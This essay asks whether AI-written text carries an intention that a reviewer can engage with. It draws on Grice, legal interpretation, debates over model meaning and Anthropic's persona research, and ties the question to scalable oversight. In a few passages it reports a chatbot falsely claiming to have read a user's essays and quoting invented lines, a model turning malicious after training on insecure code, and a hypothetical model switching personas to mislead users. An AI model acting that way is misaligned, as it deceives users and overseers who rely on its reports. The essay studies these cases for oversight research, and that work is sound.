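# Does AI-written text have an intention that a reviewer can engage with?

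## What a reviewer does with an author's intention

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. People now use them to write research papers, legal memoranda, software documentation and arguments, which other people have to review. A reviewer of human writing relies heavily on a guess about what the author was trying to show. People disagree about whether the same guess works on a model's writing, and they draw on the philosophy of language, linguistics and experiments with the models. The question matters in AI safety because much of the supervision of AI consists of a person reading what an AI has written and deciding whether to believe it.

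Suppose a hospital team reports a trial of a heart drug. In the discussion, the team writes that the drug "lowers" mortality, but the table shows 31 deaths among the 200 patients who took it and 19 among the 200 who did not. The sentence and the table cannot both be right, and the reviewer has to read the rest of the paper to work out which is wrong. If the team advises doctors against the drug in the abstract and spends a page on how it might damage the heart, "lowers" is a slip for "raises", and the reviewer marks the correction. If the team recommends the drug in the abstract and argues for wider use throughout the paper, "lowers" is the thesis. The problem is then more serious than a wrong word, because either someone has swapped the columns of the table or the paper's main claim is false.

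Real slips look much like this. Berghäll, Hultström and colleagues (2023), in a *Correction* to their study of critically ill COVID-19 patients, changed "higher" to "lower" in a sentence of the abstract about two immune proteins in white blood cells, and stated that their conclusions stood. They also fixed a table in which the death counts for all 78 patients and for a group of 25 were swapped. A careful reader could have caught the swap from the page alone, because the entry for the group of 25 gave ten deaths as 13 percent, which is right for 78 patients and impossible for 25. Such mismatches are not rare in human work. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (2017) gathered 17 reviews and surveys of biomedical papers and found a median level of inconsistency between abstract and full report of 39 percent, with a range of 4 to 78 percent.

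The reviewer of the heart-drug paper has used a guess about the authors' aim for *repair*, which means correcting a fault in a text by working out what its author was trying to say. The reviewer can also use the guess for *prediction*. Authors who think the drug kills people are committed to claims they may never have written down, such as that the two groups of patients were about equally ill at the start. They would probably agree to cut a weak paragraph on cost, and would resist any softening of the final warning. The guess also guides *questioning*. A reviewer has to see how an omission bears on the thesis to ask a pointed question about it, such as "Why did you leave out the patients who stopped taking the drug in the first month?" The reviewer can then check the answer against everything else the authors are trying to establish.

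Judges have had to spell out when they may correct a statute, because a court that does so too freely is making law. In *Inco Europe Ltd and Others v. First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords considered an amendment in the Arbitration Act 1996. Read literally, the amendment oddly abolished appeals from court decisions under the main part of the Act except where the Act restricted them. Lord Nicholls concluded that the draftsman had made a mistake. The amendment was in a schedule of "consequential" changes, an odd place to abolish a right of appeal. Elsewhere in the Act, the draftsman limited appeals openly, and none of the committee reports behind the Act had proposed abolishing this one. The court therefore read the missing words into the amendment.

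Before a court does that, Lord Nicholls held, it must be "abundantly sure" of three things: the purpose of the provision, that the draftsman and Parliament inadvertently failed to achieve it, and the substance, though not the exact words, of what Parliament would have enacted had anyone noticed the error. He thought the third crucial, because without it the judge would be legislating. Similarly, a reviewer who "repairs" a bad argument into a good one that the author never had in mind is rewriting the paper rather than interpreting it.

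Authors can be wrong even when a reviewer understands what they meant. A trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2018 tested a nurse-led programme for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. NEJM Journal Watch told doctors that the programme reduced hospital admissions and emergency visits, which was what the authors had concluded. The conclusion was false because of a programming error, which the authors later found themselves. AJMC's *Journal Retracts, Republishes COPD Study After Authors Find Intervention Created Harm* (2019) reported that the corrected average was 1.40 admissions and emergency visits per patient in the programme, against 0.72 under usual care. Someone had to check the analysis to find the error, because attention to the authors' purpose would not have revealed it.

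### Communicative intention and the weaker idea of an aim

Philosophers who discuss intention in language usually start from a narrower notion than the reviewer's. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished the sense in which spots mean measles from the sense in which three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full. The spots don't mean measles if the patient doesn't have it, but the rings mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is wrong about that, because the conductor meant it by them.

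For Grice, a speaker must meet three conditions to mean something. First, the speaker must want to produce a belief in a hearer. This is not enough, because a man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder wants the detective to suspect B, but he has not told the detective anything. Second, the speaker must want the hearer to recognise this intention. Herod meets both conditions when he presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist, but he has shown her that John is dead rather than told her, since the head is proof enough. Third, the hearer's recognition of the intention must help to produce the belief. Grice compares a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X to a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would convince Mr X even if he came across it by accident, but the drawing will convince him only if he thinks the person who drew it was informing him of something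 and not just doodling.

A *communicative intention* is a speaker's intention to produce a belief or response in a hearer by getting the hearer to recognise that very intention. This is a demanding requirement, because the speaker must have intentions about another mind. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) says that philosophers generally follow this approach, which comes from Grice. Some writers argue that a chatbot's words mean nothing because it has no such intentions, as in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025).

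Most of what the reviewer did with the heart-drug paper requires only that the text be organised by an aim. Grosz and Sidner's *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (1986) makes this idea precise. It divides a text into segments, each with a purpose that contributes to an overall purpose, which explains why the writer included this content and not some other. Like Grice, Grosz and Sidner require that the speaker want the hearer to recognise the purpose. This includes paying a compliment, which works only if the hearer sees it as one, but excludes frightening people by shouting "boo", which works regardless, and trying to impress them, which usually works better hidden. But an aim can organise a text even if the writer doesn't want anyone to recognise it. A proof that a mathematician scribbles on scrap paper and throws away has a clear aim that every line serves, though she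 never meant to convince anyone.

Here, *recoverable intention* means an aim that a reader can infer from a text and its context, and that explains why the parts of the text are there. Readers often rely heavily on the context. In Grice's example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. *Local fluency*, by contrast, means that each sentence follows acceptably from the few before it, whether or not the whole has a point. A page that moves from a drug's side effects to muscle pain, then to exercise, then to the price of gyms is locally fluent throughout.

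### A test a reader can apply

A reviewer can tell the cases apart by asking whether the supposed aim explains why each part of the text is there and whether it predicts which changes the author would accept.

Linguists have long asked why each part of a text is there. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) grew out of an early 1980s project to make computers write. The project's members had found no account of how texts are organized that was detailed enough to program from. The RST site's *Introduction to RST* describes a coherent text as one where readers can see a plausible reason for every part and do not feel that anything is missing. One of its examples is a magazine abstract headed "Darwin as a Geologist". According to the abstract, people now tend to see Darwin as a biologist, but his main work on the *Beagle* was geology, he saw himself as a geologist, and he contributed significantly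 to the field. If the aim is to persuade readers that Darwin really worked as a geologist, every clause serves that aim. The remark about biology is a concession, and the rest is evidence.

The author would presumably accept another example of Darwin's geological work in place of one of these. She would not accept a clause saying that his contribution to geology is no evidence that he worked as a geologist. As the RST site points out, such a clause would make the text incoherent but not contradictory, so a reviewer who looked only for contradictions would let it through. The question of which changes the author would accept is close to what Lord Nicholls demanded of a court. It is the harder of the two questions to answer correctly by luck, because the reader must commit to something that is not already on the page.

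Readers can fool themselves with a test like this. In his 1990 Tanner Lectures, *Interpretation and Overinterpretation*, the novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco discusses Gabriele Rossetti, a nineteenth-century critic who was sure that Dante had hidden a Masonic emblem of rose, cross and pelican in the *Divine Comedy*. All three words appear in the poem, as one would expect in a long Christian work, but the rose and the cross never appear together, and the only pelican is nowhere near a rose. Eco's remedy is a rule he takes from Augustine, that a reader should accept a reading of one passage if the rest of the text confirms it and drop it if another passage conflicts with it. Eco also found scrambled versions of the name Silvia throughout a poem that Leopardi wrote to a Silvia. As a kind of control, he looked for the same name in Petrarch, who loved a Laura, and found some there too, though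 fewer.

An aim also has to be specific enough that some sentences would not fit it. "To inform the reader about the drug" explains every sentence in the heart-drug paper and rules out almost no change to it. Eco makes the same complaint about metaphors: Achilles can be called a lion because both are brave, but calling him a duck because both have two legs is uninformative.

### How a language model produces text

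A model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far, including the user's request, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks one, either the likeliest or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) states the rule in general form. For a text of three tokens it comes to

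P(y₁, y₂, y₃) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂),

where p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) is the probability of the third token given the two before it. In training, developers first adjust the model so that it gives as high a probability as possible to each actual next token in an enormous body of text, most of it by people. Then they train it further on feedback, strengthening the tendencies that lead to answers which people or automatic checks rate well.

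*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally while it reads and writes, and researchers can record and alter them. A *chain of thought* is the working that a model writes out before or during its answer. It may well contain an explicit plan, but that plan is also text the model produced token by token, and even a person's stated plan is not conclusive evidence of what they intend. Grice accepted such a plan as strong evidence of intention, but pointed out that a man can plan to throw a letter in the dustbin and still take it to the post.

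Picking one token at a time does not rule out aiming at something further on. People also write one word after another, and the formula above holds for any source of text, including human authors. Suppose an essayist tosses a coin before starting. If it lands heads, she argues for the drug and opens with "Doctors"; if it lands tails, she argues against it and opens with "Regulators". A model that gives each opening word a probability of one half, and continues as she would, produces the same essays as often as she does. These probabilities are the same whether the model settled on a conclusion before the first word or the draw of the first word settled it.

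Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, call this general point the chain-rule defence. They note that it shows only that a next-token predictor could in principle reproduce the writing of someone who plans, not that training ever produces such a predictor. A popular argument on the other side is that small errors accumulate as a model writes until the text goes astray. Bachmann and Nagarajan think this shows how a model can fail to carry out a plan, but leaves open whether it had one. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't settle whether a model plans, and anyone who wants to know has to look at the activations or put the finished texts through a test like the one above.

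### Whose aim it would be

A model-written text has three candidates to credit with its aim, whereas a human-written one usually has a single obvious person. People arguing about AI-written text often switch from one candidate to another without noticing.

The aim might belong to the model, which would require something inside it that represents where the text is going and makes the text go there. Or it might belong to the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose instructions the model writes. Grice discussed a similar case, in which a traffic light's change to red means that the traffic is to stop. It sounds odd to say that the town corporation meant something by that change, yet he thought there was still "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". Similarly, in the *Inco Europe* judgment, a draftsman chose the words and the court set out to serve Parliament's purpose.

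Or the aim might belong to nobody, and be a pattern that a reader finds in the text itself. Eco thought that a reader of a published work mostly looks for this. The reader makes a conjecture about what the text as a whole is doing and checks it against the text, without asking what the writer was thinking. Eco gave an example from his own novel *The Name of the Rose*. A reader asked him how one character's fear of haste related to another character's scorn for it on the same page. Eco had no answer. He had added one of the two exchanges in proof, for the rhythm, and had forgotten about the other. He still granted that the connection was in the text.

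Where a reviewer should take a question about part of a text depends on whether that part has an aim behind it. Suppose a press officer at a drug company tells a model to write a summary that makes the drug look safe, and the summary leaves out the deaths. The omission serves the press officer's aim, so the press officer is the person to ask about it. If the summary also ends with a paragraph on the history of heart disease, that paragraph may be there only because such summaries often have one, in which case asking the press officer about it won't help.

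### Why it matters for supervising AI

*Scalable oversight* is the attempt to supervise AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided because it is too long, too technical or produced too quickly to check line by line. Its methods help the human judge, often by using other AI systems. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

A judge in that position cannot check everything and has to choose what to check. Knowing what an argument is for shows the judge which claims the conclusion depends on and which the author could drop without loss. A judge who cannot recover that aim would have to check every sentence separately. The programming blog Lambda Land (2025) describes a small-scale version of this problem. Its writer reads technical documents on the assumption that each sentence is there because its author wanted him to understand something. With model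 text, he cannot trust that the words express what the human operator intended, and he finds it exhausting to look for where they differ.

Misplaced confidence that a text has an intention may be the worse danger, because it takes no effort and so nothing alerts the reader to it. A reviewer who silently corrects "lowers" to "raises" in a document where neither word served a purpose is approving an argument the reviewer made up.

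## The view that there is nobody behind the text

Some people think that a reviewer is mistaken to look for an intention in model text, because nobody meant anything by it. They often explain this with a story from *Against Theory* (1982), an essay by Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels in the journal *Critical Inquiry*. Someone walking on a beach finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" written in the sand. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza behind.

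The walker can explain this in two ways. Either some agent wrote the lines, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or erosion produced them by accident. Knapp and Michaels argue that if erosion produced them, they only resemble words and there is nothing to interpret. *Against Theory, now with bots! On the Persistent Fallacy of Intentionless Speech* defends the essay and adds an example from the critic Stanley Fish, in which a rock seems to have the word "help" carved into it. Fish thinks that anyone who learns that erosion made the marks will lose interest in interpreting them. The critic Toril Moi objects that the walker recognises the words at once and can't choose to stop seeing them as words. The essay's defenders answer that a walker who reads them has already assumed that somebody meant them.

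Knapp and Michaels also asked whether computers can speak. They thought language without intention was impossible, so for them "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions". The beach story therefore shows only what would follow if models had no intentions, not that model text is empty.

There is also reason to doubt that a model is much like the sea. A wave could leave a stanza behind only by coincidence, but a model writes sensible English whenever someone asks because developers trained it on text that people meant, so its output seems to be neither an accident nor the work of an agent. Some philosophers compare a model to a photocopier, which intends nothing but can still produce a meaningful copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* rejects the comparison because a model responds only to statistical patterns.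 It argues that training would have led to the same model if people had produced all the same sentences in a language with English grammar but quite different meanings. That is true, but people write the sentences they do partly because of what the words mean, so it is hard to see how they would have produced the same ones.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* avoids the problem by separating what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. Suppose a doctor wants a nurse to give Mary her medicine at six. His watch reads four, so he points at Room 9 and says that "she" should have it in two hours. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. He has told the nurse to medicate Jane at seven, which he never intended. If human sentences can mean things that nobody intended, perhaps a chatbot's can too. *Large language models and linguistic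 intentionality* (2024) reaches a similar view from theories that a word gets its meaning from its history of use in a community.

This dispute matters less to a reviewer than it may seem, because *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* and *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agree that chatbots lack communicative intentions. They disagree about whether sentences need such intentions to be meaningful. A nurse who knows about the room swap can correct the doctor's order because the doctor had Mary in mind. If a chatbot produced the same order unprompted, it would have no patient in mind on either account, so the nurse would have no intended patient to correct the order to.

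### The reader's contribution

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case against finding intentions in model text. It treats meaning as something that passes between individuals and is "grounded in communicative intent". On this view, a model has no such intent, so readers supply any coherence they find in its text. People are so used to working out what others mean that they do it automatically with any fluent text, whether or not anyone meant it.

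An example in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* shows how this might work. A user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat can. The user takes "bat" to mean the animal, because an answer about sports equipment would be irrelevant and obviously false. In effect, the user pretends that a competent and cooperative speaker wrote the answer. This pretence helps the user learn something true, but it would work equally well if there were nobody behind the text.

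Underwood (2021), in *latent spaces of culture*, accepted that models did not yet represent their own purposes or a reader's state of mind. But he objected to defining meaning as intentional communication, because it is far from obvious in historical disciplines that all meaning is intentional. He has a point, but the other kinds of meaning don't help a reviewer much. A historian can learn about a town's trade from an old price list, but the list has no thesis for a reviewer to help fix.

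Bender and colleagues wrote about GPT-3 and its predecessors, before chatbots trained on human feedback became common. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* argues that this later training has not supplied the missing intentions, because it rewards texts rather than messages. For example, a chatbot might learn to favour the word "yes". When a user asks whether P or Q is right and says she thinks it's P, the chatbot answers "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. It favours the word regardless of what the word conveys. Tools and written-out reasoning may make the text more coherent, but on this account they don't change the system's preferences.

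This argument relies on a shaky inference from what developers reward to what is inside the model. Some pupils at a school that marks only exam answers still come to understand the subject, because understanding helps them get the answers right. Researchers would need to examine models' activations to learn whether training has had a similar effect on them.

### Text and the thought that produced it

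Someone can object to model text without having an opinion about the philosophy of meaning. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, TsviBT starts with a puzzle. If two people think in quite different ways but publish identical texts, how could the difference in their thinking matter to a reader who sees only the text?

TsviBT's answer is that text does not "screen off" thought. In probability theory, B screens off A from C if, for someone who already knows B, learning A gives no further information about C:

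P(C | B, A) = P(C | B).

Let B be the sentence "We checked every patient's record" in the heart-drug paper, C the fact that they did, and A the way the sentence got there. The sentence is probably true if a researcher wrote it after a month with the records, but it may well be false if a model added it because papers like this usually contain such a sentence. The equation fails because the same words are more likely to be true in the first case than in the second.

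One commenter objected that identical texts don't arise by chance, and that someone who generates thousands of sonnets and publishes the best one has used much the same judgement as someone who writes it. TsviBT conceded that the complaint about AI text weakens if the person checks the text so thoroughly that they would have changed anything wrong, but also pointed to the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three if the host knew where the car was and was always going to reveal a goat, but only half the time if he opened a door at random and happened to reveal a goat. The contestant sees the same thing in both cases, and needs to know how the host chose to work out the odds.

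This step of the argument seems right, though how a text was produced matters much more for some texts than for others. Another commenter imagined two posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers, and the other collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a model generated both, the number keeps its value because anyone can check it, but the accounts are worthless.

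TsviBT next describes model text as "structurally, temporally, and socially flat". The structural complaint is that a person's sentences give glimpses of the concepts the person thinks with, while a model's don't. When pressed by commenters, TsviBT granted that models probably have the mental states needed to handle grammar, choose between synonyms and know facts about Baghdad, but said they lack "distal mental states", the deeper processes that generate concepts. This claim is much weaker than the essay's statement that a model's sentence is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". It also may not matter to a reviewer, who needs the author to have had a thesis but doesn't much mind if the concepts in it are old.

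The essay also objects that no mind is carrying out an investigation over time. It says the model won't correct itself, run experiments or mull over contradictions. This was already doubtful in 2025, when a commenter pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking, given a complex enough scientific task, wrote code and corrected its own mistakes. Agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks, now run experiments, revise their drafts and answer questions about them. In reply to the commenter, TsviBT said the essay meant investigation that ends in new concepts. Another commenter thought this was an odd use of the word "investigate", but agreed that models are not driven to look for new concepts as people are.

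The commenter who brought up GPT-5 conceded that the model had learned nothing from the exchange, because nobody had changed its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An author who loses an argument with a reviewer may write the next paper differently, but a model with fixed weights can do so only if someone saves the argument and gives it to the model again.

The social complaint is that readers can't question the thinker or hold the thinker to any norms. TsviBT thinks that people who assert something commit to believing it for good reasons, using words roughly as their hearers do, answering questions, and accepting some damage to their reputation if they are wrong. Hearers rely on these commitments to trace claims back to their origin. Suppose David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has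 only one witness. He can find that out by asking Carol and Bob, but not from a text made of what the essay calls "unsourced quasi-consensus glosses".

Models can look up sources and cite them, which would help David. They can also answer questions, but an answer is useful only if it is connected to how the original claim came about. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* describes a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. It praised them extravagantly. When she asked whether it was reading them, it replied that it was, "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. Chatbots have improved since, but the case shows why a reviewer can't count a fluent reply as evidence that a text was open to inquiry.

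TsviBT's point about bad writing is the most relevant to reviewing. TsviBT wants to read text that is literally incorrect if a person was struggling to express something true, because "I might be able to figure out what you meant". This repair is harder if the person first gave rough notes to a model and it removed the errors that would have shown what they meant. A student who commented on the essay had been sending sketchy mathematical ideas to a PhD supervisor, who ran them through a model and sent them back. The results looked more like a publication, but the student found them garbled.

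TsviBT would therefore rather see the prompt than the text. Commenters replied that useful texts often come from long conversations with many corrections, which no single prompt would reproduce. That is a good objection to asking for the prompt. It also suggests that a reader could find the person's intention in the corrections, since they show what the person wanted from the text.

### Clear prose as evidence of thought

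Another argument concerns what readers could once infer from good writing. People who write about an idea that they haven't sorted out usually produce a mess, and it stays a mess until they sort out the idea. Clear prose was therefore evidence of clear thinking. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio

P(clear prose | clear thinking) / P(clear prose | muddled thinking).

Clear prose used to be good evidence of clear thinking, because muddled thinkers rarely wrote clearly. But a model will write up a vague idea as smoothly as a good one, so when people use one, clear prose is almost no evidence of clear thinking. Caveats and citations lose their value as evidence in the same way. Someone with a muddled argument can ask a model to find objections to it and then to hedge against them. The result looks careful but may contain no considered idea.

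A ratio of 1 means that the reader can't infer from the prose whether there was any thought behind it, so this argument can't establish that nobody is behind the text. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* tries to go further by considering why anyone would post model text. If the text contains something surprising that the poster hasn't investigated, the poster doesn't know that it's right. If the poster has investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there was no reason to post it.

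The claim about posters who have investigated is the weak one. As a commenter pointed out, writing readably is a separate skill that not everyone has. Many scientists work in a second language, and the old signal was misleading for them because their prose was worse than their thinking. Readers who are confident that they can spot model text, and that it is always bad, never find out about the model text they mistook for a person's, so they can't correct their view from experience.

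Thomas Basbøll, who teaches academic writing, thinks scholars have a particular reason to avoid generated prose. In *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*, he responds to Daniel Kodsi, the editor of the *Philosophers' Magazine*, who regards AI as one more support for writers, like a dictionary or an editor. Kodsi holds that "what matters is the research, not the researcher," and points out that research assistants, editors and peer reviewers already shape academic papers without invalidating them.

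Basbøll replies that readers still presume "authenticity, authorial intention" when authors get all this help. They assume that the people who signed the paper meant what it says. He thinks scandals in which authors blame their assistants or co-authors for errors show what happens when this presumption fails.

Basbøll also disagrees with Kodsi about what publication is for. In his view, good results circulate anyway, through talks, working papers and emails. Scholars publish to expose their results to criticism from qualified peers, and if the criticism is right, the researcher has to change, perhaps by correcting a method or recalibrating an instrument. Writing prepares researchers for this by making them work out which of their claims support which others, so that when one claim is refuted they know which others they have to give up. This is why he objects to generated prose even when everything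 in it is true.

On this account, a critic needs a person who can answer for the paper. Basbøll gives a plausible reason to expect that people who leave the writing to a model will be worse at answering for it, but no evidence of how much worse. A researcher who has gone through a model's draft line by line might still do this well, and a reviewer could find out by asking.

### Whose testimony it is

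Some commenters thought TsviBT's argument proved too much. One said nearly the same complaint would apply to hiring a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft. Another thought language models were irrelevant, and that the essay should have told people to check dubious sources, human or not, before citing them. These are good objections to the claim that model text is objectionable because no mind produced it. Ghostwriters and unreliable journalists have minds, so if their work is objectionable for the same reasons as model text, those reasons can't include the lack of a mind.

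The objections don't refute a more modest claim, that model text is not the testimony of the person who posts it. The top comment on the essay makes this claim, even for the case where models turn out to be genuine minds. If a model had a view about the heart drug and wrote the paper to argue for it, the doctor who signed the paper without studying it would be like a politician reading out a speechwriter's work. If a reviewer asked him why the paper left out the patients who stopped taking the drug, he wouldn't know. If he offered to drop a paragraph, that wouldn't show whether the argument needed it. The commenter who brought up ghostwriters agrees that people shouldn't pass off such text as their own, and thinks ghostwriting never became a problem only because it costs so much more than a model.

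The person posting can also do something about the modest claim. If they post a model's summary of a document with a note saying that they compared the two closely and found the summary accurate, the note is their testimony. They can also take responsibility for particular sentences. A LessWrong author admitted that he had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to generate a post, which he then edited substantially. A commenter was troubled by its first-person statements, including one about how much time the author had spent online unsupervised as a teenager. The author had also posted his original draft, written before he used the model, and it contained the statements the commenter had picked out, word for word. They were his own testimony, although nobody could have told that from the finished post.

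## The view that the text carries an aim, the model's or its user's

When a chatbot writes a memo urging a hospital to stop using a drug, most readers would say the chatbot is trying to persuade the hospital. Some philosophers think this is literally true, and that we can know it without examining the chatbot's internal workings. Others attribute the aim to a character the model is playing, or to the person who asked for the memo.

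### Aims as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described several ways to predict a chess computer's moves. One could work out the physics of its circuits, which is hopeless in practice, or go through its program line by line, which is slow. One could also assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and ask what such a player would do, which often narrows some thirty legal moves to a handful. Dennett called this last method the *intentional stance*. In his view, a system has an aim if crediting it with that aim lets people predict its behaviour reliably and with much less work than they would otherwise need. Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism. On these views, a system can have an aim without being conscious or having a particular part that stores the aim.

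Reviewers already do something close to this. A reviewer who supposes that the memo is meant to persuade the hospital can predict that it will include a reply to the doctors who like the drug, and that a shorter version will drop the drug's history before the death figures. If such predictions keep coming true, an interpretationist has no further question about whether the aim is real. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, is more cautious and credits chatbots with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has these if people can interpret its behaviour as showing beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them. A quasi-aim would be enough for most of a reviewer's purposes.

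This kind of aim may also be too easy to have. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA would qualify. ELIZA was a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions, and one could say that it wanted people to talk about themselves. But anyone who knows ELIZA's few rules can predict its replies better from them than from the supposed desire, so the desire adds nothing to the prediction. Nobody has a comparably short list of rules for predicting a large language model's replies.

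In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) hold that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense, not just "quasi" versions of them. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, which they take literally. Then they argue from one capacity to the next: whoever answers a question knows something, whoever knows something believes it, and whoever acts has intentions. They think it is a fallacy to dismiss all this because the system is "just" a next-token predictor. When critics point to made-up facts and bad plans, Cappelen and Dever reply that humans produce these too. They leave consciousness out of the argument. Unlike Dennett, they treat behaviour as evidence of intentions, not as what it is to have them.

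Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about what models can do to deep disagreements about language and cognition, so more examples of impressive output probably won't settle whether models have intentions. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that they do, it doesn't follow that a particular paragraph serves an intention the reviewer can engage with. People have intentions too, and they can still fill a page without any particular one in mind.

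Interpretationists also have to answer the worry that the aim is the reader's own, since a reader who looks for a purpose will usually find one, much as Eco found Silvia in Petrarch. The best protection is to predict what the text will say before reading it. A reviewer could read the first half of the memo, write down what the second half should contain given the supposed aim, and compare this with the guesses of someone who knows only that it is a hospital memo about a drug. If that person's guesses are just as accurate, the reviewer has recognised a type of document and not an aim. This seems to me a good answer in principle, but a reader has to establish the aim separately for each text.

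### The character a model writes as

Having some idea of who is writing a text and why makes it easier to predict how the text will continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story that a model completed before it was trained on feedback. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. He secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know.

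Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, think that later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many a model can write. They think chatbot users mostly deal with this character. They are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to the model itself, but readily attribute them to the Assistant. Schmidt (2023), in *You've never talked to a language model*, had already described the model as the author of a character who is no more real than Hamlet. Nostalgebraist (2025), discussing the essay *the void*, calls the model a "simulator" and the character a "simulacrum". A reader can still recover an aim from text written as a fictional character, just as people can argue sensibly about why Hamlet delays.

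Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. The model began to express a desire to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When the user's requests asked for insecure code, the same training did not have this effect. Marks and colleagues explain that slipping a security hole into someone's program suggests that the writer is malicious, but if the user asked for it, the writer just seems obliging. If they are right, how training on a text changes a model depends on what the text implies about its writer's aims.

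The character view also implies that a reviewer can repair some mistakes. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, not known the right number, or had an unrelated reason, such as sending a coded message. They think most odd chatbot mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, come from gaps in the model's knowledge. A reviewer can repair a mistake like that because the character was trying to give the right number.

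But a document needs one aim throughout, and a model may not stick to one character. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its chain of thought, answered that the sum was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. They compare the model to an actor with contradictory stage directions. They also imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers trained it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject came up. The system would then mislead users even though neither character lied. Similarly, a model could write a long report's methods section as a cautious statistician and its recommendations as a salesman, so that a reader could find an aim in each section but no single aim for the whole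 report.

A character's aims may not be the only ones that shape a text. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, the model would solve a problem about dice, and if tails, it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. When they had the model continue the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the same model before its later training typically gave each side about even odds. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected what the model wrote as the user. If that also happens in longer texts, an article that a model writes in the voice of a drug lobbyist could lean in a direction that no lobbyist would choose.

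Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain. On one extreme view, the model is an alien creature wearing the Assistant character as a mask. On the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. A reviewer who correctly identified the character's aim would have fully accounted for the aim behind the text only if something close to the second view is right.

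The character may also change from one run to the next. In nostalgebraist's view, developers left the Assistant underspecified and models filled in the gaps, so a user can't be sure whether the "Claude" who turns up will comply with a request. Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, replies that people also play several characters, for instance when they act or change how they speak to suit the people they are with. This shows that someone can switch characters and still have aims, but a person's characters normally share a memory and a reputation, which makes those characters less likely to contradict one another.

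Chalmers has a better reply. He ties the quasi-agent to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the model. Suppose ten runs of the same prompt produce seven memos against a drug and three in favour. Each memo may have a clear aim, although the model has no settled view of the drug. The reviewer should then ask any questions in the conversation that produced the memo, because a model that is shown the memo in a new conversation is only another reader. This doesn't settle whether the original quasi-agent would stand by its position.

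### Testing what a sentence is for

A reader can be confident about a memo's aim and still not know why a particular sentence is in it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that helps with this. Roughly, an agent acts in order to cause an outcome if some other action would have served the agent just as well, had that action also been certain to cause the outcome.

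In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, he would be just as happy to leave the garage alone, so he started the fire to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so he didn't start it to destroy the car.

The formal version compares the agent's actual policy π, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, with an alternative policy π̂. Leaving out some detail, the agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

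E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

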